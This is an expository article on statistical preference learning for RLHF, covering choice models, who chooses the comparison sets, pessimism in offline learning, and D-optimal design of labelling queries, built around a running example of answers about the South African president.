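# Learning preferences when the responses to compare are fixed in advance and when the learner chooses them

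## What a comparison tells a learner, and who decides what is compared

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates, from people's judgments, how much they value one option over another. Search engines have long relied on it. People rate the pages that an engine retrieves, and engineers train the next version on those ratings. More recently, developers have also used it in training language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer shows people several answers to the same prompt and uses their choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

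Human judgments are expensive, and a person can compare only a handful of answers at a time, so someone, or some rule, must decide which answers a labeller sees. In some settings the comparison sets (the answers shown together) exist before learning starts, and the learning algorithm, or learner, can at most choose which of them to send for labelling. In others the learner builds the sets from a larger pool. The usual formulas for how people choose apply in both settings, but the learner can find out different things with them in each.

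### One question with several answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, but adds that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. The labeller prefers GPT-4's answer. Another model could have answered with only the name "Cyril Ramaphosa".

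The question is the context and the three answers are responses. To learn anything that carries over to other questions, the learner needs each response described by a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which may also depend on the context. In practice these numbers come from inside a language model, with 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. This example uses only two. The first is 1 if the answer names Ramaphosa and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the answer warns that it may be out of date and 0 otherwise. The bare answer is (1, 0), the cautious answer is (1, 1) and the Zuma answer is (0, 0).

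A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a),$$

where $x$ is the context, $a$ the response, $\phi(x,a)$ the feature vector and $\theta$ the list of weights. Say that the true weights are (2, −1), so that the right name is worth two points and a caveat costs one. The bare answer has reward 2, the cautious answer 1 and the Zuma answer 0. The learner knows the feature vectors but not the weights, and the whole problem is to estimate the weights from what labellers do.

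Treating the reward as linear in fixed features is a simplification. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that reward training for OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT could also adjust the features. Like most theory in this field, their analysis keeps the features fixed and fits only the last layer of weights.

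### From rewards to choices

People do not always pick the response with the higher reward. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model makes the chance that response $a$ beats response $b$ a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

In the PRISM pair, the cautious answer scores 1 higher than the Zuma answer, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ that a labeller prefers the cautious answer. About one labeller in four would choose the answer that names the wrong president. The bare answer, which scores 2 higher than the Zuma answer, would be preferred to it 88% of the time.

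When a labeller ranks more than two responses, the standard choice is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of picks. The labeller takes a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what is left, and so on, and each pick has a probability proportional to $e$ raised to the reward:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(x,a_k)}}.$$

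With three answers, the chance of the "correct" ranking (bare, cautious, Zuma) is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49.$$

So even labellers who follow the model exactly would produce the right order only about half the time, and the exact reverse about 2% of the time. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry-Luce. The formula also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between any two responses stay the same whatever other responses are shown.

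Both formulas depend only on differences in reward. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. They also can't reveal the weight of a feature that all the responses in a set share. The two Ramaphosa answers differ by (0, −1), so a comparison between them gives information about the caveat and none about the name. The bare answer and the Zuma answer differ by (1, 0), which isolates the name. The pair that PRISM actually contains differs by (1, 1). Ten thousand labels on that pair would give a precise estimate of the sum of the two weights, but would not show whether people like caveats or put up with them to get the right name.

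If no set contains a contrast that separates the two weights, no estimation method can separate them afterwards. This is the main reason it matters who chooses the responses in each set.

There is also the question of how much a label says about the contrast it does contain. Under Bradley-Terry-Luce the standard measure, Fisher information, is

$$I = p(1-p)\, z z^\top,$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two feature vectors and $p$ the chance that the first response wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.20 for the cautious answer against the Zuma answer, and 0.10 for the bare answer against the Zuma answer. A comparison with a foregone conclusion teaches little. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe good queries as those with a large difference in features and an outcome that is not nearly certain. These two aims can pull against each other, since a large difference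 in features often makes for a lopsided contest. And $p$ depends on the weights that the learner is trying to find.

### Scores instead of comparisons

A labeller can also give each response a mark of its own. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, model such absolute feedback as the true reward plus noise,

$$y_k = \theta^\top \phi(x,a_k) + \eta_k,$$

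with independent noise $\eta_k$, zero on average, for every response in the set. Their motivation is the way people assign relevance judgments to search results. For the three answers above, a labeller might return 1.7, 1.2 and 0.3.

A set of $K$ responses now gives $K$ separate observations of the feature vectors rather than of their differences. The learner can therefore estimate the level of the reward, and can learn something even from a single response shown alone. This relies on the assumption that the noise in the scores is independent. A labeller in a generous mood raises all the scores in a set together, which violates the assumption but would not change the same labeller's ranking.

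The information in a score also has no factor like $p(1-p)$. It depends on the feature vector and the noise, not on the unknown weights. A learner that collects scores under this model can work out the most informative questions before anyone has answered one, while a learner that collects comparisons can do so only approximately.

### Who picks the question, and who picks the answers

Papers on collecting preferences often call their methods "active", a word that covers at least three things: who picks the context, who picks the responses to compare, and whether later picks depend on earlier labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that differ in what they choose. A 2023 method by Mehta and colleagues picks the prompt and one of the two answers, and picks the other answer at random. A 2024 method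 by Ji and colleagues picks answers in a similar way but takes the prompts as they come. Another 2024 method, by Muldrew and colleagues, picks both prompts and answers by a rule of thumb based on uncertainty. The method Das and colleagues propose lets the learner choose the prompt and both answers, and re-estimates the weights after every label.

Four cases cover most of what follows.

A learner given a finished dataset chooses neither the prompts nor the responses to compare. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, prompts come from a fixed distribution, existing models generate $K$ responses to each, and a labeller ranks them before the learner receives the data.

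A learner that chooses among given sets has some control. Mukherjee and colleagues start from a collection of questions, each with its own fixed list of $K$ unlabeled answers. The learner decides which questions to send out for labeling, and how often. It cannot swap an answer from one list for another, so if every list held only a cautious answer and a Zuma answer, the only contrast available would be (1, 1).

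Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, remove that restriction. The learner has $N$ responses, all to one context in the basic version, and chooses which $K$ of them a labeller sees together. Formally, the learner still chooses from a list of sets, but the list now includes every possible set of $K$ responses. With 100 responses taken four at a time, that makes 3,921,225 sets. The learner computes its preferred mix of sets before the first label arrives.

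Finally, the learner can choose which responses to compare in each round. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025), each round begins with a prompt drawn from a distribution that the learner does not know. The learner chooses between two and $K$ responses to that prompt, receives a ranking of them and updates its estimate before the next prompt arrives.

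| Case | Who picks the context | Who picks the responses in the set | Do later picks use earlier labels? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished dataset | Fixed in the data | Fixed in the data | The learner makes no picks | Zhu and colleagues |
| Choosing among given sets | The learner, by picking a set | Fixed in advance | No, in this design | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Choosing $K$ of $N$ by a precomputed design | Only one context in the basic version | The learner | No | Thekumparampil and colleagues |
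| Composing sets round by round | Arrives from outside | The learner | Yes | Lee and colleagues |

The learner in Lee and colleagues composes its own sets of responses but cannot choose the prompt, while the learner in Mukherjee and colleagues can choose the most useful prompt but must accept the responses attached to it. The table is therefore not strictly ordered from least control to most. Which setting is closer to practice depends on the application. Das and colleagues argue that a developer who collects preferences for a language model controls both prompts and responses, unlike the learner in much of the earlier theory. A service that learns from its users as they type cannot choose the prompts.

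### Active without being adaptive

The last of the three matters is whether later picks use earlier labels. A selection rule that uses them is called adaptive. A rule can be active, meaning it decides what people see, without being adaptive.

Mukherjee and colleagues say explicitly that their method is of this sort. It computes a probability for each list from the feature vectors of all the lists, then draws lists with those probabilities until the budget runs out. The labels collected along the way do not change the probabilities. Thekumparampil and colleagues do the same with sets they put together themselves, although their subtitle includes the words "Active Human Preference Learning". The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use "active" both for picking the next question based on the current estimate and for picking a batch from a pool of existing pairs.

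The term "online" is also unreliable. In their comparison of earlier work, Lee and colleagues call both precomputed designs online, apparently because no labels exist when learning begins. They also describe the problem of Mukherjee and colleagues as online learning to rank. Mukherjee and colleagues disagree, because algorithms for online learning to rank return a list for a query that the environment has chosen and so cannot solve a problem in which the learner chooses the query. The information that the selection rule uses is a better guide than either term.

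A precomputed design is practical because a developer can send the whole batch to many labellers at once. Its drawback is that the learner cannot know in advance which contests will be close, so the design needs a substitute for the unknown factor $p(1-p)$ above. Mukherjee and colleagues use a lower bound that holds for any weights they allow. They assume that feature vectors and weights have length at most one, so no two rewards differ by more than 2 and every pairwise probability stays between 12% and 88%. If real labellers are sometimes nearly unanimous, the assumption fails, and a rule that updates on their labels can improve more on a fixed design.

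### Four measures of success

Papers also differ in what they want the learner to get right. Four measures are common.

Prediction error is the distance between estimated and true rewards, or between estimated and true differences in reward when the data are comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues square the errors, add them up within each list and take the worst list:

$$\max_i \sum_{z \in A_i} \big(z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2,$$

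where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta^*$ the truth and $A_i$ the collection of feature vectors, or of their differences, for list $i$.

The number of wrongly ordered pairs measures how often the learner would put two responses in the wrong order, regardless of the size of the errors. Mukherjee and colleagues count such pairs over all lists. Thekumparampil and colleagues report them as a fraction of all pairs, so a loss of 0.02 on 100 responses means that 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrongly ordered.

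The suboptimality gap looks only at the response that the learner would finally choose. A policy is a rule that picks a response for each context, and the gap is the expected reward lost by using the learned policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the best one $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[r(x,\pi^*(x)) - r(x,\hat\pi(x))\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution from which contexts come.

Cumulative regret is the total reward lost, over all rounds, because the learner showed people something other than the best response. It is the usual measure for dueling bandits, a family of adaptive methods that repeatedly show two options and observe which one wins. Some work on dueling bandits instead uses simple regret, which counts only the loss from the final choice.

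A result for one measure is not a result for another, because each ignores errors that another counts. Go back to the three answers, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and take three learners that have arrived at different weights:

| Learned weights | Estimated rewards (bare, cautious, Zuma) | Squared prediction error over the three pairs | Wrongly ordered pairs | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
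| (2, 0.2) | 2, 2.2, 0 | 2.88 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| (2, −3) | 2, −1, 0 | 8 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| (6, −3) | 6, 3, 0 | 24 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The learner with the smallest prediction error is the only one that would give the user the wrong answer. It slightly overrates the caveat, which is enough to change which response ranks first. The weights (6, −3) are far too large but order every pair correctly. The weights (2, −3) fall between these two. They order one pair wrongly, but that pair is at the bottom of the ranking, so the mistake doesn't affect a policy that shows only its top-ranked response.

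A prediction error can reverse the order of two responses only if it is larger than the true difference between their rewards. Bounds on wrongly ordered pairs therefore include the differences in reward, while bounds on prediction error do not.

Cumulative regret can be high even when the learner estimates the weights well. Suppose it spends 50 rounds comparing the bare answer with the cautious one and 50 comparing the bare answer with the Zuma answer. These comparisons are sensible because together they isolate both weights. If each round's regret is the average loss of the two answers shown, the learner accumulates 25 points in the first 50 rounds and 50 in the next 50, for a total of 75, and it may well finish with perfect weights. This regret is harmless when paid labellers make the comparisons, because nobody relies on the bad answers, but in a live product the loss falls on users.

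The term "suboptimality gap" is used for two different measures. The formula above averages over contexts, as Zhu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues do, while Das and colleagues take the worst context. If a policy loses one point of reward on one of a thousand equally common questions and nothing on the rest, its gap is 0.001 by the average and 1 by the worst case. A proof that a method fails in the worst case may therefore describe a failure that few users would ever encounter, and a policy with a small average gap may still answer a rare question very badly.

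A learner can estimate the weights well and still choose badly, even outside toy examples with hand-picked weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with $n$ pairwise comparisons, the error in the usual estimate of the weights shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, measured along the directions that the dataset covers. But they also construct cases in which the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected suboptimality gap of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above one.

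## Learning from comparisons that have already been collected

A learner with a finished dataset must still decide how to turn the labels into weights and how much to rely on those weights when it picks a response, and the second decision causes most of the problems.

### Fitting weights to pairs

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. For $n$ pairs, let $z_i$ be the feature vector of the response that won comparison $i$ minus that of the response that lost. The estimate is

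$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}.$$

This is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues note, so standard software can fit it. Suppose 400 labellers compare the bare answer with the Zuma answer and 352 of them choose the bare one. The two answers differ only in the name, so the estimated weight on the name is $\log(352/48) \approx 1.99$, close to the true 2. If all 400 had chosen the bare answer, a larger weight would always fit better, so there would be no finite estimate. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by limiting the length of the weight vector to at most $B$.

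### Rankings, kept whole or broken into pairs

Two estimators are commonly used for rankings. The full-likelihood estimator chooses the weights that maximise the product of the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the observed rankings. Rank-breaking splits each ranking of $K$ responses into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and runs the logistic regression above, as if a different labeller had judged each pair. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI used rank-breaking to train the reward model for InstructGPT.

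Rank-breaking uses the correct model for each pair, because under Plackett-Luce the chance that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley-Terry-Luce probability for that pair, whatever else is in the set. But it wrongly treats the pairs from one ranking as independent. If a labeller ranks the bare answer above the cautious one and the cautious one above the Zuma answer, the bare answer must also rank above the Zuma answer, yet the regression counts that third comparison as new evidence.

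Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. They give the variances as matrix formulas, which simplify when all the responses in a set are equally good. The variance of an estimated difference in reward is then proportional to

$$\frac{K-1}{K-H_K} \ \text{ (full likelihood)}, \qquad \frac{4(K+1)}{3K} \ \text{ (rank-breaking)},$$

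with $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. In this case rank-breaking needs about 6% more rankings than the full likelihood for sets of four and 14% more for sets of nine. The loss never exceeds a third, however large the set. Simulations that Zhu and colleagues ran in 2023, on synthetic data with three features and up to 500 rankings, show the same pattern: both errors shrink, the full likelihood has the smaller one, and the difference is wider for sets of nine than for sets of four.

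Breaking rankings into pairs loses a modest amount of precision, but the standard errors are a bigger problem. Software that treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as independent reports a variance 3.3 times too small in the equal-reward case. Computing the variance by ranking instead of by pair avoids this error.

In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, Han and Xu (2023) prove that both kinds of estimator converge, with approximately normal errors, when sets differ in size and some items appear far more often than others. They give each item its own value instead of deriving values from shared features. They too describe a trade-off between precision and the amount of computation.

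### Which directions the data cover

Neither estimator can recover a contrast that is missing from the sets. Zhu and colleagues measure how well the data cover each direction through the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top,$$

which is the design matrix divided by the number of comparisons. They bound the quantity $\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta-\theta^*)}$, which weighs an error in each direction by how much the data compared it. With only the PRISM pair, it would be zero even for a learner that overrated the name by five points and underrated the caveat by five.

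If responses share no features and each has its own value, coverage depends on which responses have been compared. The comparisons form a graph, with a line between any two responses that some labeller has compared. If the responses fall into two groups with no line between them, no amount of data within the groups can show which group is better. Zhu and colleagues therefore need the graph to be connected, as do Han and Xu.

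Coverage can also be thin because some responses are rarely drawn. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) calculate how many randomly drawn pairs are enough to identify the best response in a fixed list. This number grows with $1/\mu_{\min}^2$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the chance of drawing the rarest response, so it is a hundred times larger if that chance is 1% instead of 10%. It also grows when labellers choose less consistently.

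### An answer that nobody has judged

We can add a third feature to the running example, equal to 1 if the answer includes a summary of the politician's career. Labellers dislike the summary, and its true weight is −1. The dataset contains 400 comparisons of the bare answer with the Zuma answer (labellers chose the bare answer in 352) and 400 of the bare answer with the cautious one (they chose the bare answer in 292). It contains only three comparisons of the Zuma answer with and without the summary, and labellers preferred the version with the summary in two of them. By chance, at least two of three labellers would prefer the summary about 18% of the time.

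Each kind of comparison isolates one feature, so the estimated weights are 1.99 for the name, −0.99 for the caveat and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for the summary. The table gives rewards relative to the plain Zuma answer.

| Answer | Times shown | True reward | Estimated reward | Standard error | Estimate minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 800 | 2 | 1.99 | 0.15 | 1.68 |
| Cautious | 400 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
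| Zuma with career summary | 3 | −1 | 0.69 | 1.22 | −1.76 |
| Bare with career summary | 0 | 1 | 2.69 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

A policy that ranks answers by the point estimate picks the bare answer with a career summary. No labeller has seen that answer, and it is one point worse than the best one. Another 10,000 labels on the first two kinds of comparison would not help, because the error is in the third weight. A policy that ranks answers by the last column picks the bare answer without the summary.

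Zhu and colleagues prove their lower bound of 0.1 with a similar construction, which has four responses. All comparisons but one isolate the second feature, and the remaining one isolates the first, whose true weight is −1. In about 27% of datasets, that one label favours the worse response, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy picks a response worth −0.9 or −1 instead of one worth 0.1. The best response never appears in the data. The pessimistic policy can still find it, because the best response differs from one in the data only in the second feature, which labellers have compared many times. Coverage depends on features rather than individual responses, so a response that nobody has judged may be safe to choose.

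### Pessimism and its guarantee

Subtracting an uncertainty term before choosing is called pessimism, a standard idea in offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn to act from a fixed record of past actions. Zhu and colleagues build a set of weights that contains the true ones with probability at least $1-\delta$. They score each policy by its lowest expected reward under any weights in the set, and pick the policy with the highest score. For a linear reward, this score is the estimated reward minus a penalty that grows in directions the data covers poorly.

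The argument for why it works is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its pessimistic estimate. The gap splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)].$$

The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$, and the last part is at most zero whenever the pessimistic estimate is a lower bound. This leaves only the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy, so a pessimistic learner needs good data only on the policy it aims to match. A learner that follows the point estimate can be misled by an overestimate of any response, so it needs good data on every policy it might choose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this requirement all-policy coverage.

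For rankings of $K$ responses, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{gap} \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\|.$$

For rankings, $\Sigma$ averages over all the pairs within each set.

| Term | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Number of features | The bound grows as $\sqrt d$ |
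| $n$ | Number of rankings, or of pairs if $K=2$ | The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ |
| $K$ | Responses per ranking | A factor of $K^2$ with the full likelihood; absent for pairs and for rank-breaking |
| $\gamma$ | How lopsided a contest can get, given the reward range | The bound grows as $1/\gamma$ |
| $\lambda$ | A small number that keeps the matrix invertible | Adds error, but limits the penalty in directions with no data |
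| Last factor | How well the data cover the best policy | 1.42 in the example above |

The last factor depends on coverage. In the example, with the Zuma answer as the reference $v$ and $\lambda$ set to zero, it is 1.42 because the bare answer is best and well tested. If the career-summary version had been best, the factor would have been 16.4.

The reference vector $v$ is included because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If a dataset only compares the bare and cautious answers, the uncertainty about each answer's reward is infinite without a reference. Subtracting one answer's features from both makes the uncertainty finite and doesn't change which answer wins. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

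The dependence on $K$ is misleading. It makes the full likelihood look worse than rank-breaking as sets grow, which is the opposite of the large-sample result. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis.

The reward range has a much larger effect. If feature vectors have length at most $L$, two rewards can differ by up to $2LB$, and for pairs $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. (The printed lemma for pairs has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof gives $2LB$.) With $L=B=1$, $1/\gamma$ is 9.5. With $B=5$ it is about 22,000, and keeping the same bound would take more than five million times as many comparisons as with $B=1$. This is a worst case in which every comparison could be as lopsided as the range permits, and real datasets rarely look like that.

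Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the order $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the coverage factor on every problem. Pessimism's dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage is therefore the best possible, but the lower bound leaves open whether the exponential dependence on the reward range is necessary.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered options even when they are good. If people liked career summaries, the policy in the example would still give the bare answer, and because the dataset is finished, no new comparisons would correct the mistake.

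### Checking a dataset before trusting it

The constant $C$ is unspecified, so the bound can't be used to calculate a numerical guarantee for a given dataset. Anyone with the data can still calculate the parts of the bound that matter.

The smallest eigenvalue of the unnormalised matrix $M=\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ measures how much data there is in the direction the dataset covers least. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, summarise the guarantee for pessimism on one person's data as a gap of order $\sqrt{d/\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is this eigenvalue after a small regularising term is added. In the example, the three eigenvalues are 400, 400 and 3. The eigenvector for the smallest is (0, 0, 1), which corresponds to the career summary, so the dataset of 803 labels is only as good as three labels in that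 direction.

For language models, the smallest eigenvalue alone is too strict a test. A thousand comparisons span at most a thousand directions, so with 4,096 features the smallest eigenvalue is zero, even though most of the directions missing from the data may never affect a choice. From the start, the learner can drop directions in which no candidate responses differ.

The more useful calculation is for the choices that the policy will make. For each prompt in a sample, $z$ is the difference in features between the response the policy would pick and a well-tested alternative, and the estimated lead $\hat\theta^\top z$ is compared with its standard error. For pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{z^\top \hat H^{-1} z}$, where $\hat H=\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)z_i z_i^\top$ is the total Fisher information from the comparisons. If $\hat H$ is singular, adding $\lambda I$ makes it invertible.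 The career-summary answer leads the bare answer by 0.69 with a standard error of 1.22, so the lead is very weak evidence that it is the better answer.

Both calculations assume fixed features. When training also changes the features, the matrix no longer describes the model by the end of training. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that stays above zero however many labels there are.

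### Does a language model need explicit pessimism?

Developers rarely deploy the policy that maximises the learned reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Zhu and colleagues suggested that such a penalty serves some of the same purpose as pessimism.

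Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, go further and prove that with the penalty in place the plain estimate is enough. The number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy then grows as $1/\varepsilon$, where the usual rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the data need to cover only a single policy. The reason is the shape of the best policy, which is

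$$\pi(a\mid x) \propto \pi_0(a\mid x)\, e^{\eta f(x,a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $f$ a reward between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ a number that is larger when the penalty is weaker. Such a policy can make a response at most $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as the reference model does, so it cannot put all its weight on something the reference model almost never writes.

This is consistent with the earlier failure result because the two papers measure success differently. Wu and colleagues include the penalty in the objective, while the suboptimality gap measures only reward. The protection also depends on $\eta$. Suppose the reference model writes the bare answer 50 times as often as the version with a career summary. The estimated lead of $\log 2$ multiplies the odds of the summary version by $2^\eta$. With $\eta=1$, the bare answer is still 25 times as likely, but with $\eta=10$, the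 untested summary version is about 20 times as likely as the bare answer.

The source of the responses in the dataset also matters. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case limit for every method that learns only from pairs sampled in advance from a base model. If a different language model generated the responses, the limit depends on that model's coverage instead. A penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model gives only weak protection when the labelled responses came from another source.

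### Scores, conversations and labellers who disagree

A finished dataset may contain scores, which developers often convert into pairs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare fitting the scores directly with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt. They allow each prompt to have an arbitrary shift that raises or lowers all its scores together, as a generous labeller might. Taking differences cancels the shift, but it also discards information about features shared by responses to the same prompt and can increase the variance. For linear rewards, neither method is always better. Differences work better when the shifts are large and hard to model, while raw scores work better when the shifts are small and the responses to each prompt are very similar. In their bounds for a finite list of candidate reward functions, part of the error shrinks only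 as the number of prompts grows, so adding responses to existing prompts doesn't reduce that part.

Labellers may also compare whole conversations or other sequences of actions. Rewards then add up over the steps, which widens the reward range and worsens $\gamma$. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) weakens the coverage requirement for this case, so the data need only cover the individual steps of one good policy instead of its complete sequences.

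Nearly all of this theory assumes that everyone shares the same weights. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues drop that assumption and merge data from people who seem to have similar preferences. Merging raises the smallest eigenvalue, at the risk of bias from people whose preferences turn out to differ. In experiments on synthetic data and on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, they report a suboptimality gap 61% lower than that of a baseline that groups people by k-means clustering. When even the merged data contain too little information about a direction, their second algorithm collects a few more comparisons in that direction from the person, so the learner is then choosing its data.

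## Choosing which given sets to send for labelling

The career-summary dataset had 803 labels, and only three of them concerned the summary. If a developer could collect 803 labels again on the same three questions, an even split of about 268 each would cut the standard error of the summary's weight from 1.22 to about 0.13. The standard error for the name would rise only from 0.15 to 0.19.

An even split is the obvious choice here because each question isolates one feature. But with thousands of questions and overlapping features, the developer needs a rule for dividing the budget. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, provides such rules. In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues extended one of them from single observations to whole comparison sets, which they call lists. They named their method Dope, short for "D-optimal preference elicitation".

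### What a D-optimal design maximises

A D-optimal design divides the budget to maximise the determinant of the design matrix. For the career-summary dataset the matrix is diagonal, with entries 400, 400 and 3, so the determinant is 480,000. One more comparison about the name would raise it by 0.25%, to 481,200, while one more about the summary would raise it by a third, to 640,000. Each further comparison about the same feature brings a smaller proportional gain, so maximising the determinant favours queries about features that labellers have rarely compared.

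Other criteria also turn the matrix into a single number. The Stanford slides list A-optimal designs, which minimise the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal designs, which maximise the smallest eigenvalue. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the learner's predictions. This criterion is closest to what a learner needs, because it concerns predictions instead of weights, but a maximum over many predictions is awkward to minimise directly. In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the G-optimal and D-optimal designs are the same. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this result in the usual way, by computing a D-optimal design to control the largest prediction variance.

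### The steps of Dope

The learner starts with $L$ lists of $K$ responses each and a budget of $n$ queries. In each query, it sends one list to one labeller, and it can send the same list many times.

1. The learner writes each list $i$ as a matrix $A_i$. If labellers will score the responses, the columns are the $K$ feature vectors. If they will rank them, the columns are the $K(K-1)/2$ differences between feature vectors.
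2. It finds the probabilities $\pi(i)$ that maximise
$$\log\det V_\pi, \qquad V_\pi=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\pi(i)\,A_iA_i^\top .$$
3. It draws $n$ lists with these probabilities and collects the labels.
4. It estimates the weights, by least squares from scores or by the full Plackett-Luce likelihood from rankings.
5. It computes an estimated reward for every response in every list, including lists that no labeller saw, and sorts each list by these rewards.

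For rankings, the list with the bare, cautious and Zuma answers has the three differences (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and its $A_iA_i^\top$ has determinant 3. A list with only the cautious and Zuma answers has the single difference (1, 1) and determinant 0, because comparing those two answers cannot separate the two weights.

A design over lists differs from a design over individual responses because the learner cannot select one informative response without the others on its list. In an illustration on Mukherjee and colleagues' conference poster, with four lists of two responses each, a traditional design picks lists 1, 3 and 4, while the design over lists picks 2, 3 and 4. Averaging the feature vectors in each list would simplify the problem but lose information. For example, a list with feature vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has an average of zero, although it is very good for learning the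 first weight.

### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem for lists

For any probabilities $\pi$, define the variance of list $i$ as

$$v_i(\pi)=\operatorname{tr}\big(A_i^\top V_\pi^{-1}A_i\big).$$

If labellers give scores with noise of variance one, and each list receives exactly its share of the queries, then $v_i(\pi)/n$ is the expected squared error of the learner's predictions for list $i$, added up over its responses. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent, provided that the columns of all the matrices together span all $d$ dimensions:

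- $\pi$ minimises the largest $v_i(\pi)$.
- $\pi$ maximises $\log\det V_\pi$.
- The largest $v_i(\pi)$ equals $d$, the number of features.

They also prove that some optimal $\pi$ gives positive probability to at most $d(d+1)/2$ lists.

The proof starts from an identity. Whatever the probabilities, the average of the variances, weighted by $\pi$, is

$$\sum_i \pi(i)\,v_i(\pi)=\operatorname{tr}\big(V_\pi^{-1}V_\pi\big)=d .$$

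The largest variance can't be smaller than the average, so it is at least $d$ for every design. The variance $v_i(\pi)$ is also the derivative of $\log\det V_\pi$ with respect to $\pi(i)$, so if some list had a variance above $d$, moving a little probability to it would increase the determinant. A design that maximizes the determinant therefore leaves no list with a variance above $d$.

The number of lists is limited because a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix has only $d(d+1)/2$ free entries. If a design uses more lists than that, some weighted combination of their matrices $A_iA_i^\top$ cancels to zero. The learner can then change the lists' probabilities in proportion to these weights, without changing $V_\pi$, until one list's probability reaches zero.

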